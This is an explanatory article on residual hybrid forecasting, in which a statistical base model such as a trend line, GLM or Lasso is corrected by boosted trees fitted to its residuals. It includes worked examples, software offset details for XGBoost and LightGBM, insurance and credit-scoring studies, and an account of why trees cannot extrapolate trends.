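# Residual hybrids: forecasting with a statistical base model corrected by boosted trees

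## What is a residual hybrid?

A residual hybrid is a forecasting method that uses two models one after the other. The first is a statistical model of a familiar kind, such as a fitted trend, a regression or an autoregression (a formula that predicts a series from its own recent values). The second is a more flexible learner, and it predicts the error that the first is likely to make. The forecast is their sum:

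forecast = base prediction + predicted residual

The *base model* supplies the first term. The *residual* is the observed value minus the base model's prediction, and the *correction* is the second model's prediction of the residual. The version now taught in data science courses uses gradient-boosted trees for the correction, though much of the research uses neural networks or other learners.

For example, *A decision integration strategy for short-term demand forecasting and ordering* (2020) describes a residual hybrid that forecasts daily demand for red blood cells. A standard decomposition method called STL splits past demand into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. Boosted trees then predict the remainder from clinical data, and the forecast is the sum of the trend, the seasonal pattern and the predicted remainder.

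### A worked example

Suppose a bakery wants to know how many loaves it will sell on each day of next week. Sales have grown steadily, so the owner fits a straight line to them:

base prediction = 200 + 0.5 × day number

This is a *parametric model*. The owner chooses the shape of the formula beforehand and uses the data to estimate only two numbers, the starting level and the daily growth. The line predicts 250 loaves for day 100. If the bakery sells 310, the residual is +60.

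Day 100 is a Saturday, and the residuals have a weekly pattern. Sales run 20 loaves below the line on weekdays, 60 above it on Saturdays and 40 above it on Sundays. These cancel over a week, because the residuals of a least-squares regression with an intercept always average zero over the data it was fitted to. They also have zero correlation with every input of the regression, as OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* explains. So a second linear regression on the same inputs would correct nothing. The second model needs new inputs (here, the day of the week), a function of a different shape, or both.

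A *decision tree* sorts data into groups with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. For a new case, it predicts the average outcome in the group where the case falls. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) gives an example from electricity: if the temperature is above 30°C, the time is 10 a.m. and the day is a Wednesday, then demand is 6 gigawatts. To choose each question, the fitting algorithm tries the candidates and keeps the one that reduces the squared error most. If the tree is limited to one question about the bakery's residuals, the algorithm picks "is it the weekend?", and the tree predicts +50 on weekends and −20 on weekdays.

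*Gradient boosting* adds up many such small trees. Each new tree predicts the residuals left by the sum so far, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of that prediction to the sum. This fraction is the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree moves the correction by +5 at weekends and −2 on weekdays. This leaves residuals of 55 loaves on Saturdays, 35 on Sundays and −18 on weekdays. The second tree fits these residuals and adds another +4.5 at weekends and −1.8 on weekdays. After ten trees the weekend correction is about +33. By then the difference between Saturday and Sunday matters more than the remaining weekend effect. If the data include the day's name, the eleventh tree therefore separates Saturday from the other six days.

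Boosting works better when it adds only a fraction of each tree. Friedman (2001) tested this in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that set out gradient boosting in its general form. In a simulation with 5,000 observations, he measured the error of boosted trees as a share of the error of the best constant prediction. When the algorithm added each tree in full, the lowest error was 0.48, after 15 trees. At a learning rate of 0.125, it was 0.32, after 146 trees. A rate of 0.03 took 855 trees and did not reduce the error further. Friedman could not explain why the small steps helped so much.

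The bakery's forecasts have two kinds of error. The straight line falls 60 loaves short on Saturdays, and it would fall about as short if the owner had fitted it to a different period of sales. This is *bias*, the error a method makes on average over the training samples it might have received. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A tree with a group for rainy Saturdays in the school holidays may base that group's prediction on two days of sales, and two different days would give a very different number. Shallow trees have low variance and high bias, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains, and boosting reduces the bias by fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. With enough trees, however, the model will eventually fit the noise in its training sample.

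For that reason the size of the residuals is a poor guide to how good the forecasts will be. The owner cares about *out-of-sample error*, the error on days that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Even in very simple methods, the prediction for a past day can depend on later data. The "drift" method predicts each day's sales as the previous day's plus the average daily change. The course slides *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* give its formula, which computes the average change from the first and last days of the record. Its "prediction" for the second day therefore depends on the final day's sales, and nobody could have made it at the time.

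If the owner makes the forecasts on Sunday evening, that evening is the *forecast origin*, and next Saturday is at a *horizon* of six days. Ordinary residuals are errors one step ahead, whereas the Saturday forecast is made six days ahead, a difference that the course *Forecasting in R* stresses. Sunday's sales can help predict Monday's, but Friday's sales, which would help predict Saturday's, are not yet known on Sunday evening.

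### Boosting from a better starting point

The bakery's correction came from boosting, and boosting is itself a method of repeatedly fitting residuals. The hybrid changes only where it begins. For squared error, Friedman's algorithm starts from the average of the observed values and then repeats two steps:

F₀(x) = average of y

rₘ = y − Fₘ₋₁(x)

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν · hₘ(x)

Here x stands for the inputs, rₘ for the residuals at step m, hₘ for the small tree fitted to them, and ν for the learning rate. A residual hybrid replaces the average in the first line with the base model's prediction f(x) and keeps the rest of the algorithm the same. With no trees, the hybrid is the base model. Statisticians call such a pair *nested models* because the smaller is a special case of the larger.

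An average is a bad starting point for a growing bakery. Boosted trees that start from it have to build the slope out of many small steps, and Goulet Coulombe (2026) argues in *LGB+* that this wastes data when samples are small and the signal is mostly linear. The trees also cannot extend the slope beyond the last day in the training data.

In practice there are two ways to do the same thing. The forecaster can subtract the base prediction from the data and boost on the difference, or hand the base prediction to the boosting software as an *offset*, a fixed starting prediction for each row of data. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, supports the offset directly. According to the documentation page XGBoost's *Intercept*, the software normally estimates one constant from which every row starts, and a user who supplies a separate value for each row overrides it. Under squared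 error both routes minimise the same quantity, since

(r − g)² = (y − (f + g))²

where r = y − f is the residual and g the correction. One small difference remains: boosting on the subtracted data starts from the average residual. For a least-squares line that average is zero, and the two routes coincide.

The identity holds only for squared error. Suppose the outcome is a count, such as the number of insurance claims, and the base model is a *generalised linear model* (GLM), a regression that transforms the output of a linear formula to suit counts, amounts or yes-or-no outcomes. Plain subtraction no longer gives the right target, so boosting fits *pseudo-residuals*. These measure, for each observation, in which direction and how strongly a small change in the prediction would reduce the chosen measure of error. The offset still works, but on the transformed scale. Under the logarithmic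 transformation usual for counts, a correction of 0.2 multiplies the base forecast by e^0.2, an increase of about 22%, rather than adding 0.2 claims. XGBoost's documentation therefore warns users to pass in the GLM's output before it is transformed back to counts.

### Where the idea came from

Residual hybrids have roots in at least two fields that seem to have had little contact. In time series research, the second model was at first a neural network. The best-known early example is *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model* (Zhang, 2003). ARIMA models predict a series linearly from its past values and past errors, after differencing to remove a trend. *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids* (Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, 2005) explains the reasoning. It treats a series as the sum of a linear part and a non-linear part. A linear model captures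 the first, so any non-linear pattern must be in the residuals, where a network can find it. In the paper's equations, the network's only inputs are the last few residuals, whereas the bakery's trees used the calendar. A forecaster can use either. *Predicting Bed Demand in a Hospital using Neural Networks and ARIMA models* (Joy and Jones, 2005) took the same approach to emergency admissions at a hospital in south London.

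Actuaries arrived at residual hybrids through GLMs, which they had long used to price insurance. Miller (2010), in *The Rise and Rise of Hybrid Modelling*, described "residual fitting" to a meeting of Australian insurance actuaries as one of three ways to combine a GLM with decision trees. Miller argued for the pairing on the grounds that a GLM fits broad effects that hold across a whole portfolio, while trees pick out small regions where claims behave unusually. Later actuarial work replaced the trees with a neural network. In Wüthrich and Merz's "combined actuarial neural network" (*Yes we CANN*), the classical model sits inside the network, and the modeller can either freeze the classical model's coefficients or let training adjust them.

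Forecasting research has also paired linear models with trees. For example, *Explainable boosted linear regression for time series forecasting* (2020) fits regression trees to the residuals of a linear regression to group errors that share a source. But many practitioners probably meet the idea in *Hybrid Models*, a lesson in a course on Kaggle, the data science competition site. The lesson uses linear regression to fit a quadratic trend to monthly US retail sales in two industries before 2016, then trains XGBoost on the residuals, with the industry and the month of the year as inputs. The forecast for 2016 to 2019 is the sum of the two models' predictions.

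More recent hybrids use other kinds of base model. *When Do Corrective Features Help?* (2026) corrects black-box forecasters, whose inner workings the user need not know, with 200 boosted trees at a learning rate of 0.1. Its reason for using trees is that the remaining errors cluster in promotions, rare events and sudden shifts in the series, and a linear correction cannot fit these errors.

### Correcting, averaging and feeding in

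The word "hybrid" also covers other combinations, and results for one kind do not carry over to the others. In *Using the "forecastHybrid" package*, a hybrid is a weighted average of three complete forecasts of the same series, each with a weight of one third. Kaggle's lesson distinguishes "boosted" hybrids, which fit residuals, from "stacked" hybrids, which use one model's predictions as an input to another.

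In averaging, each model forecasts sales in full, and the final number lies between the two forecasts. Say the bakery's line gives 250 for next Saturday and a separate boosted model of sales gives 310. The equal-weight average is 280, which removes only half of the line's Saturday shortfall, whereas a correction of +60 would remove all of it. But if the boosted model is wrong by 40 loaves, averaging passes on only 20 loaves of that error, while a correction that is wrong by 40 passes on all 40.

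Feeding in the base forecast gives the trees one more column of data, next to the weekday and the weather, from which they predict sales directly. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, works this way. Prophet, a statistical model of trend and season, supplies an input to several tree models, and the final forecast is a weighted combination of the tree models' outputs alone. Whether or not the trees use the base forecast, they build their predictions from past sales, so a base forecast that keeps climbing does not lift the final forecast with it. A residual hybrid instead adds the trees' correction to the full base forecast.

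Miller tried a version of all three on the same data, about 110,000 workers' compensation claims, of which 1.5% led to a particular kind of payment. The models ranked claims by their chance of payment and were tested on a random quarter of the claims. Boosted trees ranked the riskiest 15% of claims better than the GLM, and the GLM ranked the rest better. Miller compared the models by the area under the gains curve, which measures how quickly one finds the paid claims when working down the ranking. On this measure, a plain average of the two models improved on the GLM by 3.1% and on the trees by 1.4%. Residual fitting improved on them by 3.2% and 1.5%.

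Correcting beat averaging by only a tenth of a percentage point on one random split, which is far too little to show that correcting is better. The random split also tests how well the models rank similar claims, which is easier than forecasting a later period. Miller's residual hybrid reversed the usual order by fitting the boosted trees first and then using their predictions as the GLM's offset. Feeding tree output into the GLM gained only 0.3% over the GLM alone, but the comparison was uneven because Miller gave the GLM the ten groups from a single decision tree instead of the full boosted model's predictions.

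## How is the hybrid built, and how does it produce a forecast?

Building the hybrid takes four steps, and a fifth produces the forecast. The first four use only data from up to the forecast origin.

1. Choose a base model f and fit it to the observed values y, using inputs x.
2. Compute the residual for every past period t: rₜ = yₜ − f(xₜ).
3. Choose the inputs z for the trees. Some of them may also be inputs of the base model.
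4. Boost on the residuals as in the bakery example, starting from a correction of zero. The sum after M trees is the correction g(z).
5. For a future period, compute f(x) and g(z) from that period's inputs, and add them.

The last step is often the hardest, because it needs inputs from a future period.

### Eight periods of sales

Suppose a shop has sales figures for eight periods and ran a promotion in periods 3 and 6. The base model is a straight line, 100 + 2t.

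| Period | Promotion | Base prediction | Sales | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 102 | 100 | −2 |
| 2 | no | 104 | 102 | −2 |
| 3 | yes | 106 | 112 | +6 |
| 4 | no | 108 | 106 | −2 |
| 5 | no | 110 | 108 | −2 |
| 6 | yes | 112 | 118 | +6 |
| 7 | no | 114 | 112 | −2 |
| 8 | no | 116 | 114 | −2 |

This line is the least-squares fit to the sales.

In this example, each tree makes a single yes-or-no split, on either promotion or period number. The best split on period number, such as separating periods 1 and 2 from the rest, reduces the sum of squared residuals from 96 to about 85. Splitting on promotion reduces it to zero, so the first tree splits on promotion and predicts +6 for promotion periods and −2 for the others.

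With a learning rate of 0.1, that tree contributes +0.6 and −0.2. It leaves residuals of 5.4 and −1.8, which have the same pattern as before at nine tenths of the size, so the second tree splits on promotion again. So does every later one. After M trees the correction for a promotion period is

6 × (1 − 0.9^M)

which comes to 3.9 after 10 trees and 5.97 after 50. The correction for an ordinary period is −1.3 after 10 trees and −1.99 after 50.

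For period 10 the line gives 120. With 50 trees, the forecast is 120 + 5.97, or about 126, if the shop plans a promotion, and about 118 if it doesn't. With only 10 trees, the promotion forecast would be 123.9, which misses about a third of the correction. Extra trees can only help here because these invented sales contain no noise. With real sales, two promotions would be weak evidence for a correction of +6.

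### Which inputs go to which model

The base model should get the inputs whose effect the forecaster can write as a formula and expects to continue beyond the data. The main one is the trend, and forecasters usually give the period number only to the base model. The trees should get inputs whose effects are irregular or depend on other inputs, such as a promotion that works on Saturdays but does little on Mondays.

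Either the base model or the trees could have fitted the promotion effect in the example. A regression on the period number and a yes-or-no promotion variable fits all eight sales exactly, as 98 + 2t + 8 × promotion, and also forecasts 126 for period 10. An effect this simple belongs in the base model, because the regression needs three coefficients and the hybrid needed a line and fifty trees.

The choice matters more when an input moves together with the trend. Suppose the shop had run its promotions in periods 7 and 8, again selling 8 more units in each. A line fitted without the promotion variable rises by 3.14 per period instead of 2, because the promotions look like growth, and it predicts 126.3 for period 10. If that period has no promotion, a correction that uses only the promotion variable lowers the forecast to 125.4, although ordinary sales would be 118. The trees cannot correct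 the slope, because they fit only the line's residuals and the line has already absorbed most of the promotion effect. An input like this has to be in the base model, whether or not the trees also use it.

Some hybrids give both models the same inputs. *Interpretable Boosted GLM* (Gawłowski and Wang, 2025) does this for French motor insurance claims, with a GLM as the base and XGBoost for the correction. Because the trees have no new information, they can improve the forecast only by adding curves and interactions that the GLM lacks. For example, they raised the coefficient on driver's age for the youngest drivers and reversed it for those aged about 22 to 38, while the GLM already fitted older drivers well. Gawłowski and Wang suggest splitting age into three bands inside the GLM in response. When the trees find a pattern that the modeller can explain, the modeller can move it into the base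 model and refit the trees to what is left.

The residuals in the table come from the same data used to fit the line, so they tend to be smaller than the line's errors on new data. The difference is small for a two-coefficient line, but a flexible base model calls for out-of-fold residuals, each computed for an observation that the base model was not fitted on.

### Counts, probabilities and positive amounts

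Adding a correction in the original units works when errors are about the same size everywhere. Suppose a chain has a large shop that sells 100 units a day and a small one that sells 10, and a promotion that the base model misses raises sales by 30% in both. The residuals are +30 and +3. A tree that groups the two shops together predicts the average, +16.5, so the forecast is 116.5 for the large shop, which will sell 130, and 26.5 for the small one, which will sell 13. More splits could separate the shops, but the trees would have to learn the promotion effect separately for each size of shop.

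A multiplicative correction avoids this. The trees' output goes on the logarithmic scale:

log μ = log f(x) + g(z), which means μ = f(x) × e^g(z)

where μ is the hybrid's prediction. Now a single correction of log 1.3, or 0.262, is right for both shops, and no correction can push a forecast below zero. Beard and Gawlowski (2026), in *pyIBLM*, a guide to software for such hybrids, give the general rule: the two predictions multiply when the GLM uses a logarithmic transformation and add when it uses none.

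For positive amounts, a shortcut is to take logarithms of the data and run the whole hybrid on them with squared error. *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) does this for the boosted trees that predict the size of insurance claims under a lognormal assumption. But if the errors on the log scale are normal with standard deviation σ, transforming the forecast back gives the median, and the mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2). With σ = 0.5, the uncorrected forecast is about 12% below the mean, which matters when a shop or an insurer adds forecasts up.

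Boosting with an offset keeps the data in their original units and changes the loss function, the measure of error that the trees reduce. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) argues that squared error is poorly suited to claim counts and skewed claim amounts, and uses the Poisson deviance, the standard measure of error for counts, for the number of claims. In the table below, F is the offset plus the trees so far, on the transformed scale. The software fits each new tree to the negative gradients, also called pseudo-residuals.

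| Outcome | Prediction | Loss | Negative gradient | Offset | Objective in XGBoost | Objective in LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count (Poisson) | μ = e^F | μ − y log μ | y − μ | log f | `count:poisson` | `poisson` |
| Yes or no (logistic) | p = 1/(1 + e^−F) | −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) | y − p | log(f/(1 − f)) | `binary:logistic` | `binary` |
| Positive amount (gamma) | μ = e^F | y/μ + log μ | y/μ − 1 | log f | `reg:gamma` | `gamma` |

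For counts and probabilities the gradient turns out to be the plain residual, observed minus predicted. What differs from ordinary residual fitting is the next step. To set the value for a group of observations, the software divides the sum of their gradients by the sum of the loss's second derivatives, which are μ for a count and p(1 − p) for a probability. For the two shops this gives (30 + 3) / (100 + 10) = 0.30 on the log scale. The software multiplies that by the learning rate, and later trees bring the total to 0.262. (In practice both libraries add safeguards that make the steps smaller.)

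Actuaries can think of this calculation in terms of *exposure*, the length of time a policy was in force. A GLM for claim counts includes the logarithm of exposure as an offset, so a policy insured for three months has a quarter of the expected claims of an otherwise identical full-year policy. Hainaut, Trufin and Denuit (2022), in *Response versus gradient boosting trees, GLMs and neural networks under Tweedie loss*, show that under Poisson loss the prediction so far acts as a new exposure. If the base model predicts 0.1 claims for a policy, the policy's exposure for the next tree is 0.1, and the tree estimates the ratio of actual to expected claims. The offset in a hybrid is therefore the log exposure plus the log of the base model's predicted claim rate. For a policy in force for three months with an expected rate of 0.1 claims a year, it is log 0.25 + log 0.1 = log 0.025.

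Hainaut and colleagues also show that dividing gives the same fit as an offset. The modeller replaces each count y with y/f, the ratio of actual to expected claims, and weights the row by f. The weights are essential. For example, if two of ten policies with 0.1 expected claims each have one claim, and ten policies with one expected claim each all have exactly one, there are 12 claims against 11 expected, so the right correction is about +9%. The unweighted average of the ratios is 1.5, which gives a correction of +50%, because each claim on a low-risk policy counts as a ratio of 10. For gamma-distributed amounts the weights are all equal, so division alone is enough. The RDocumentation page for *train_iblm_xgb* describes a hybrid that uses the ratio as its target whenever the link is logarithmic, so anyone who uses it for counts should check how it weights the rows.

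Rare events can still cause problems when the model uses an offset. The original form of gradient boosting chooses each tree's splits by least squares on the gradients. When almost no policy has a claim, the gradients cluster near whole numbers, which least squares handles poorly. Hainaut and colleagues compared this method with boosting directly on the counts, using 62,436 Swedish motorcycle policies with 693 claims. On the held-out fifth of the data, the direct method's Poisson deviance was slightly lower with single-split trees and more clearly lower with deeper ones. XGBoost and LightGBM also use second derivatives to choose splits, which probably brings them closer to the direct method.

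Gawłowski and Wang tested a hybrid with a multiplicative correction on 678,013 French motor policies with 36,012 claims. They used 70% of the policies for fitting, 15% to decide when to stop adding trees and 15% for testing. Compared with predicting the same claim rate for everyone, the GLM reduced the Poisson deviance by 4.2%, the hybrid by 12.1% and XGBoost alone by 12.7%. The correction therefore closed nearly all of the gap between the GLM and XGBoost alone. The GLM was simple and its inputs had little preparation, which left the trees plenty to correct.

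Their paper also shows that a single correction can be large. For one policy, the GLM predicted 0.294 claims and the trees multiplied this by 0.378, giving 0.111. An insurer may not want to move so far from a model it has already explained to its regulator. Gawłowski and Wang therefore propose limiting the multiplier to between 1 − p and 1 + p, then rescaling the corrections so that they average 1. With p = 0.5, the forecast for this policy would be about 0.147 before rescaling. With p = 0, the hybrid is the same as the GLM.

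### Passing the base forecast to the software

In XGBoost the offset is an argument called `base_margin`. In LightGBM, another boosting library, it is `init_score`, which CRAN's *Package {lightgbm}* defines as the base prediction from which boosting starts. LightGBM can also read it from a file with one number per row of data. Both libraries take the offset on the transformed scale, so a base probability of 0.05 is entered as log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94.

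XGBoost and LightGBM behave differently when forecasting. XGBoost adds the offset to the trees' output only if the user supplies it again for the new rows, so XGBoost's worked example sets it on both the training and the test data. If the user forgets, the forecast starts from the same constant for every row and omits the base model. LightGBM's prediction leaves out the initial score. In *lightgbm usage of init score results in no boosting*, a post on the programming forum Stack Overflow, user1488793's code adds it back by hand on the log-odds scale before converting to a probability.

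In that code, a third of the six rows had a positive outcome, and the initial probability was 0.3 for all of them. The software returned a correction of exactly zero because both groups of rows had the same share of positives, so no split could reduce the loss and the trees never grew. Without an initial score, LightGBM starts from the average by default and gives 0.333. If an initial score is supplied, it starts from that score instead, so a base model that is slightly wrong everywhere can stay slightly wrong if the inputs give the trees nothing to split on.

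The offset does not have to come from a model the forecaster fitted. Heaphy's *An Extension of 'Tidymodels' Supporting Offset Terms* gives the example of life insurers, who often start from an industry mortality table and fit an adjustment for their own customers.

### A hybrid that adds to probabilities

A credit-scoring study from August 2026 took the other route and corrected probabilities by plain addition. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, start from a logistic regression, which lenders favour because they can explain each coefficient to a regulator. It gives each person a probability p. XGBoost then fits the raw residuals y − p, where y is 1 or 0, using squared error and 300 to 500 shallow trees at a learning rate of 0.03 to 0.05. The hybrid's prediction is

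clip(p + α(x) · r̂(x), 0, 1)

where r̂ is the predicted residual and α is a weight that depends on how uncertain the logistic regression is. In the East African data described below, α was 0.8 at p = 0.5 and fell towards 0.2 as p approached 0 or 1. "Clip" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1.

The formula needs clipping because nothing else keeps the sum between 0 and 1. A person with p = 0.05 has a residual of either −0.05 or +0.95, so the average residual of such people cannot be below −0.05. But the trees group people by their inputs, and a group may also include people with p = 0.5, most of whom had y = 0. The group's average residual could easily be −0.3. For the person with p = 0.05, α is 0.31, and the sum is 0.05 − 0.31 × 0.3, or about −0.04. Clipping raises this to exactly zero, a forecast that the event is impossible. It also gives everyone below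 zero the same score, so the lender can no longer rank them.

Kanziga and colleagues finish with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to convert scores into probabilities. This moves the zeros to a small positive number but cannot restore the ranking lost among them. Adding the correction on the log-odds scale avoids the problem, because no correction can then give a probability below 0. The person with p = 0.05 starts at −2.94, and a correction of −1 gives a probability of 0.019.

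Tests of the hybrid used two data sets. One covers 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, about 22% of whom defaulted the next month (these results come from Kanziga's earlier thesis). The other is a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, where the hybrid predicts whether a person has a bank account, a stand-in for whether a lender would consider them. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

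| Model | AUC, Taiwan | AUC, East Africa | Brier score, East Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.158 |
| Logistic regression with Platt scaling | – | 0.854 | 0.088 |
| XGBoost alone | 0.775 | 0.873 | 0.143 |
| Hybrid with Platt scaling | 0.776 | 0.869 | 0.085 |

The correction improved the ranking by 0.057 in Taiwan and 0.015 in East Africa, and the hybrid was statistically indistinguishable from XGBoost alone. Refitting the two models in turn several times added only 0.0006. The 46% cut in the Brier score reported in the abstract deserves less credit, because the logistic regression gave extra weight to the rare outcome, which inflated its probabilities. Platt scaling alone corrected nearly all of the resulting error. The hybrid had a Brier score of 0.092 even without Platt scaling, so much of the trees' correction seems to have undone this inflation, which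 Platt scaling does just as well with only two parameters.

Working on the probability scale also affects how a lender can explain the hybrid's predictions to a regulator. Kanziga and colleagues measure the logistic regression's share of each prediction as p divided by the sum of p and the size of the correction. A correction of 0.05 leaves a share of 94% for someone with p = 0.8 but only 50% for someone with p = 0.05. Predictions for high-risk people therefore look well explained almost automatically. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a log-odds version for future work. The share was below 70% for about six in ten people in both data sets. In East Africa this was true of 66% of rural respondents and 48% of urban ones, so the people with the least access to banks were also the most likely to get a score that a lender would struggle to explain.

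### Forecasting several periods ahead

The horizon made no difference in the promotion example because the line needs only the period number and the shop knows its promotion plans. Forecasting is harder when either model uses recent values of the series, because at a horizon of three periods the two values just before the forecast period are not yet available.

In *recursive* forecasting, the forecaster predicts the next period, treats that prediction as an observation when predicting the period after, and so on. *Direct* forecasting fits a separate model for each horizon, and each model uses only information available at the forecast origin.

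Recursion does little harm with a linear base model, because putting an average into a linear formula gives the right average out. This fails with trees. Suppose the trees add a correction of +4 if the last residual was above 3 and 0 otherwise, and the next residual is equally likely to be +6 or −2. The correction for the period after that is then equally likely to be +4 or 0, so the forecast should use the average, +2. A recursive forecast instead puts the average residual, which is also +2, into the trees. Since 2 is below the threshold, the correction comes out as 0.

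So a sensible design lets the base model run recursively and fits one correction model per horizon, an approach that forecasting researchers have worked out in detail. The correction for horizon h must then use residuals from forecasts made h periods ahead:

residual = y(t + h) − base forecast of y(t + h) made at time t

Ordinary residuals are one-step errors, so they are the wrong target for trees that correct forecasts further ahead. Suppose an autoregression predicts each value as 0.8 times the one before, and the series runs 10, 9, 9. The ordinary residual for the last value is 9 − 0.8 × 9 = 1.8. A forecast of that value made from the 10 would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4, an error of 2.6. A correction fitted to the one-step errors will be too small for forecasts two periods ahead.

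Direct corrections leave less training data at longer horizons. A series of 60 months gives at most 48 examples of a twelve-month-ahead error, and fewer in practice, because the base model needs some history before its first forecast. Each of the twelve models also fits different noise, so the forecast may jump between neighbouring months for no real reason. One compromise is to train a single correction model on all horizons, with the horizon as an input, so that the trees can learn patterns the horizons share.

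### When the future inputs are unknown

Some inputs, such as the calendar and the shop's own prices, are known in advance. The simplest way to handle the others is to lag them by at least the forecast horizon. A week-ahead forecast can use sales from the same weekday one week before the target date, because that figure is available when the forecast is made.

Weather is a harder input to handle, because last week's temperature is a poor guide to next week's. The forecaster can use a weather forecast instead, but the trees should then be trained on old weather forecasts made at the same horizon, not on measured temperatures. Trees fitted to measurements will react too strongly to forecasts, which are often wrong. Where no archive of old forecasts exists, the forecaster should at least test the hybrid with forecast temperatures, or the test will overstate its accuracy in use.

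If the unknown input is a decision, such as a promotion that a manager has not yet approved, the useful output is one forecast for each possibility. In the example, the forecast for period 10 is 126 with a promotion and 118 without. To get a single number, the forecaster can weight the two by their probabilities. The shop ran promotions in a quarter of past periods, so the weighted forecast is 0.25 × 126 + 0.75 × 118 = 120. This equals the line's prediction before any correction, because the past frequency of promotions alone gives the forecaster no reason to adjust it.

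## Why is the trend left to the base model?

Boosted trees can follow a rising trend closely within the training data, but their forecast goes flat after the last date in it. It also goes flat above the highest price or temperature in the data. The base model's formula can continue the trend beyond the data, which is the main reason for leaving the trend to the base model.

### What a tree predicts beyond its data

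A tree groups data by comparing inputs with thresholds, and the fitting algorithm places every threshold between two values in the training data. If the highest threshold on the period number is 7.5, periods 8, 10 and 1,000 are above every period threshold. If their other inputs are equal, they fall into the same group and get the same prediction.

In the promotion example, sales followed 98 + 2t, plus 8 in a promotion, so sales in period 10, with a promotion, should be 126. Suppose the forecaster skips the line, fits one tree directly to the sales of periods 1 to 8, and keeps splitting until each group holds a single period. The tree cannot forecast more than 118, the highest sales in those periods, which came in period 6. Once the tree has separated periods 6 to 8 from the rest, it has to split period 6 from the other two, and the promotion and the period number do this equally well. The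 forecast for period 10 is 118 if the software splits on the promotion and 114 if it splits on the period number.

A *random forest*, which averages many deep trees fitted to random resamples of the data, has the same ceiling. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, give a short proof. Each tree predicts an average of training outcomes, and the forest averages the trees. Its prediction is therefore a weighted average of the n training outcomes,

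Ŷ(x) = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Replacing every Y with the largest one cannot lower the sum, and it turns the sum into that largest value. So the forecast is at most the largest training outcome, and by the same argument at least the smallest.

The proof does not cover boosting. Each later tree averages residuals instead of outcomes, so some outcomes can end up with negative weights in the forecast. Suppose a shop sells 100 units on an ordinary weekday, 110 on a weekday with a promotion and 110 on an ordinary Saturday, and has never run a promotion on a Saturday. Boosted trees with one split each add 10 for the promotion and 10 for Saturday, and forecast 120 for a Saturday promotion. A forest trained on the same days cannot forecast more than 110.

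Boosted trees can predict values outside the range seen in training by combining effects in a new way, but they cannot extend any single effect, such as a trend. Past the highest period-number threshold in any tree, increasing the period number no longer changes any tree's output, so it no longer changes their sum.

In practice, boosted trees also do not forecast above the largest value in their training data. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, trained boosted trees on the sales of individual customers or products and used them to forecast the total, which was far larger than any single series. On monthly Walmart sales, the forecast was 496 times too low. In a separate simulation with 48 fitted models, no forecast of the total exceeded 95% of the largest training value. The error was already 34% when the total was only 1.15 times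 the largest series. The limit at the training maximum accounts for 13 percentage points of that error. Most of the rest arises because a group's prediction is an average, which is usually below the maximum.

Tests on a random sample of the same data can miss the trees' failure to extrapolate. *Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning* (Yüksel, Bahtiyar and Soydaner, 2026) predicts the masses of hadrons, particles made of quarks, from their quark content and other properties. On held-out particles of ordinary types, XGBoost and LightGBM had typical errors of about 175 MeV, compared with 198 MeV for a small neural network. On 30 more unusual particles, their errors were 844 and 878 MeV, and the network's was 294 MeV. No training particle had more than one charm quark or more than one bottom quark, so the trees had no threshold above one and gave a particle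 with two charm quarks the same prediction as one with a single charm quark.

### Regression-enhanced random forests

In the best-documented test of leaving the trend to a formula, Zhang and colleagues correct the base model with a random forest rather than boosted trees. The base model is a *Lasso*, a linear regression that penalizes the size of its coefficients, which shrinks them and sets many to zero.

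1. Add squares, products or other functions of the inputs that subject knowledge suggests. This step is optional.
2. Fit the Lasso with a penalty λ and compute its residuals.
3. Fit a random forest to the residuals, using the original inputs.
4. Repeat for many values of λ and of the forest's two settings. Keep the combination whose summed forecast does best in cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the training data and tests it on the rest, in rotation.
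5. Forecast with the Lasso's prediction plus the forest's.

The base is an ordinary regression when λ is zero, but a very large λ reduces it to a constant and the hybrid to a plain random forest. Choosing λ by cross-validation can therefore remove the base model if it doesn't help.

In one simulation, the outcome was a partly nonlinear function of ten inputs, plus 10Z, plus noise. Z ranged from 0 to 0.8 in the 1,500 training observations and from 0 to 1 in the 300 test observations. The plain forest's errors became large once Z passed 0.8. At Z = 1, the term 10Z is 2 units above its training maximum. The forest cannot add those 2 units, whereas the Lasso's slope continues beyond the training range.

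A larger simulation had six scenarios, each with 1,000 runs of 1,000 training and 100 test observations. The outcome was linear in the inputs, partly curved, or partly curved with an interaction between two inputs. In three scenarios, all inputs had the same distribution in training and testing. In the other three, one input was mostly below 0.6 in training and mostly above it in testing.

The hybrid had lower errors than the forest in all six scenarios, and by a wide margin in the three where an input shifted. It also beat the Lasso when the outcome was partly curved, but the Lasso was slightly better when the outcome was fully linear. The paper reports these errors only as boxplots. All three formulas were linear in the shifted input, though in the one with the interaction, the slope depended on another input. The base model therefore had the right shape for extrapolation, which a forecaster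 with real data cannot count on.

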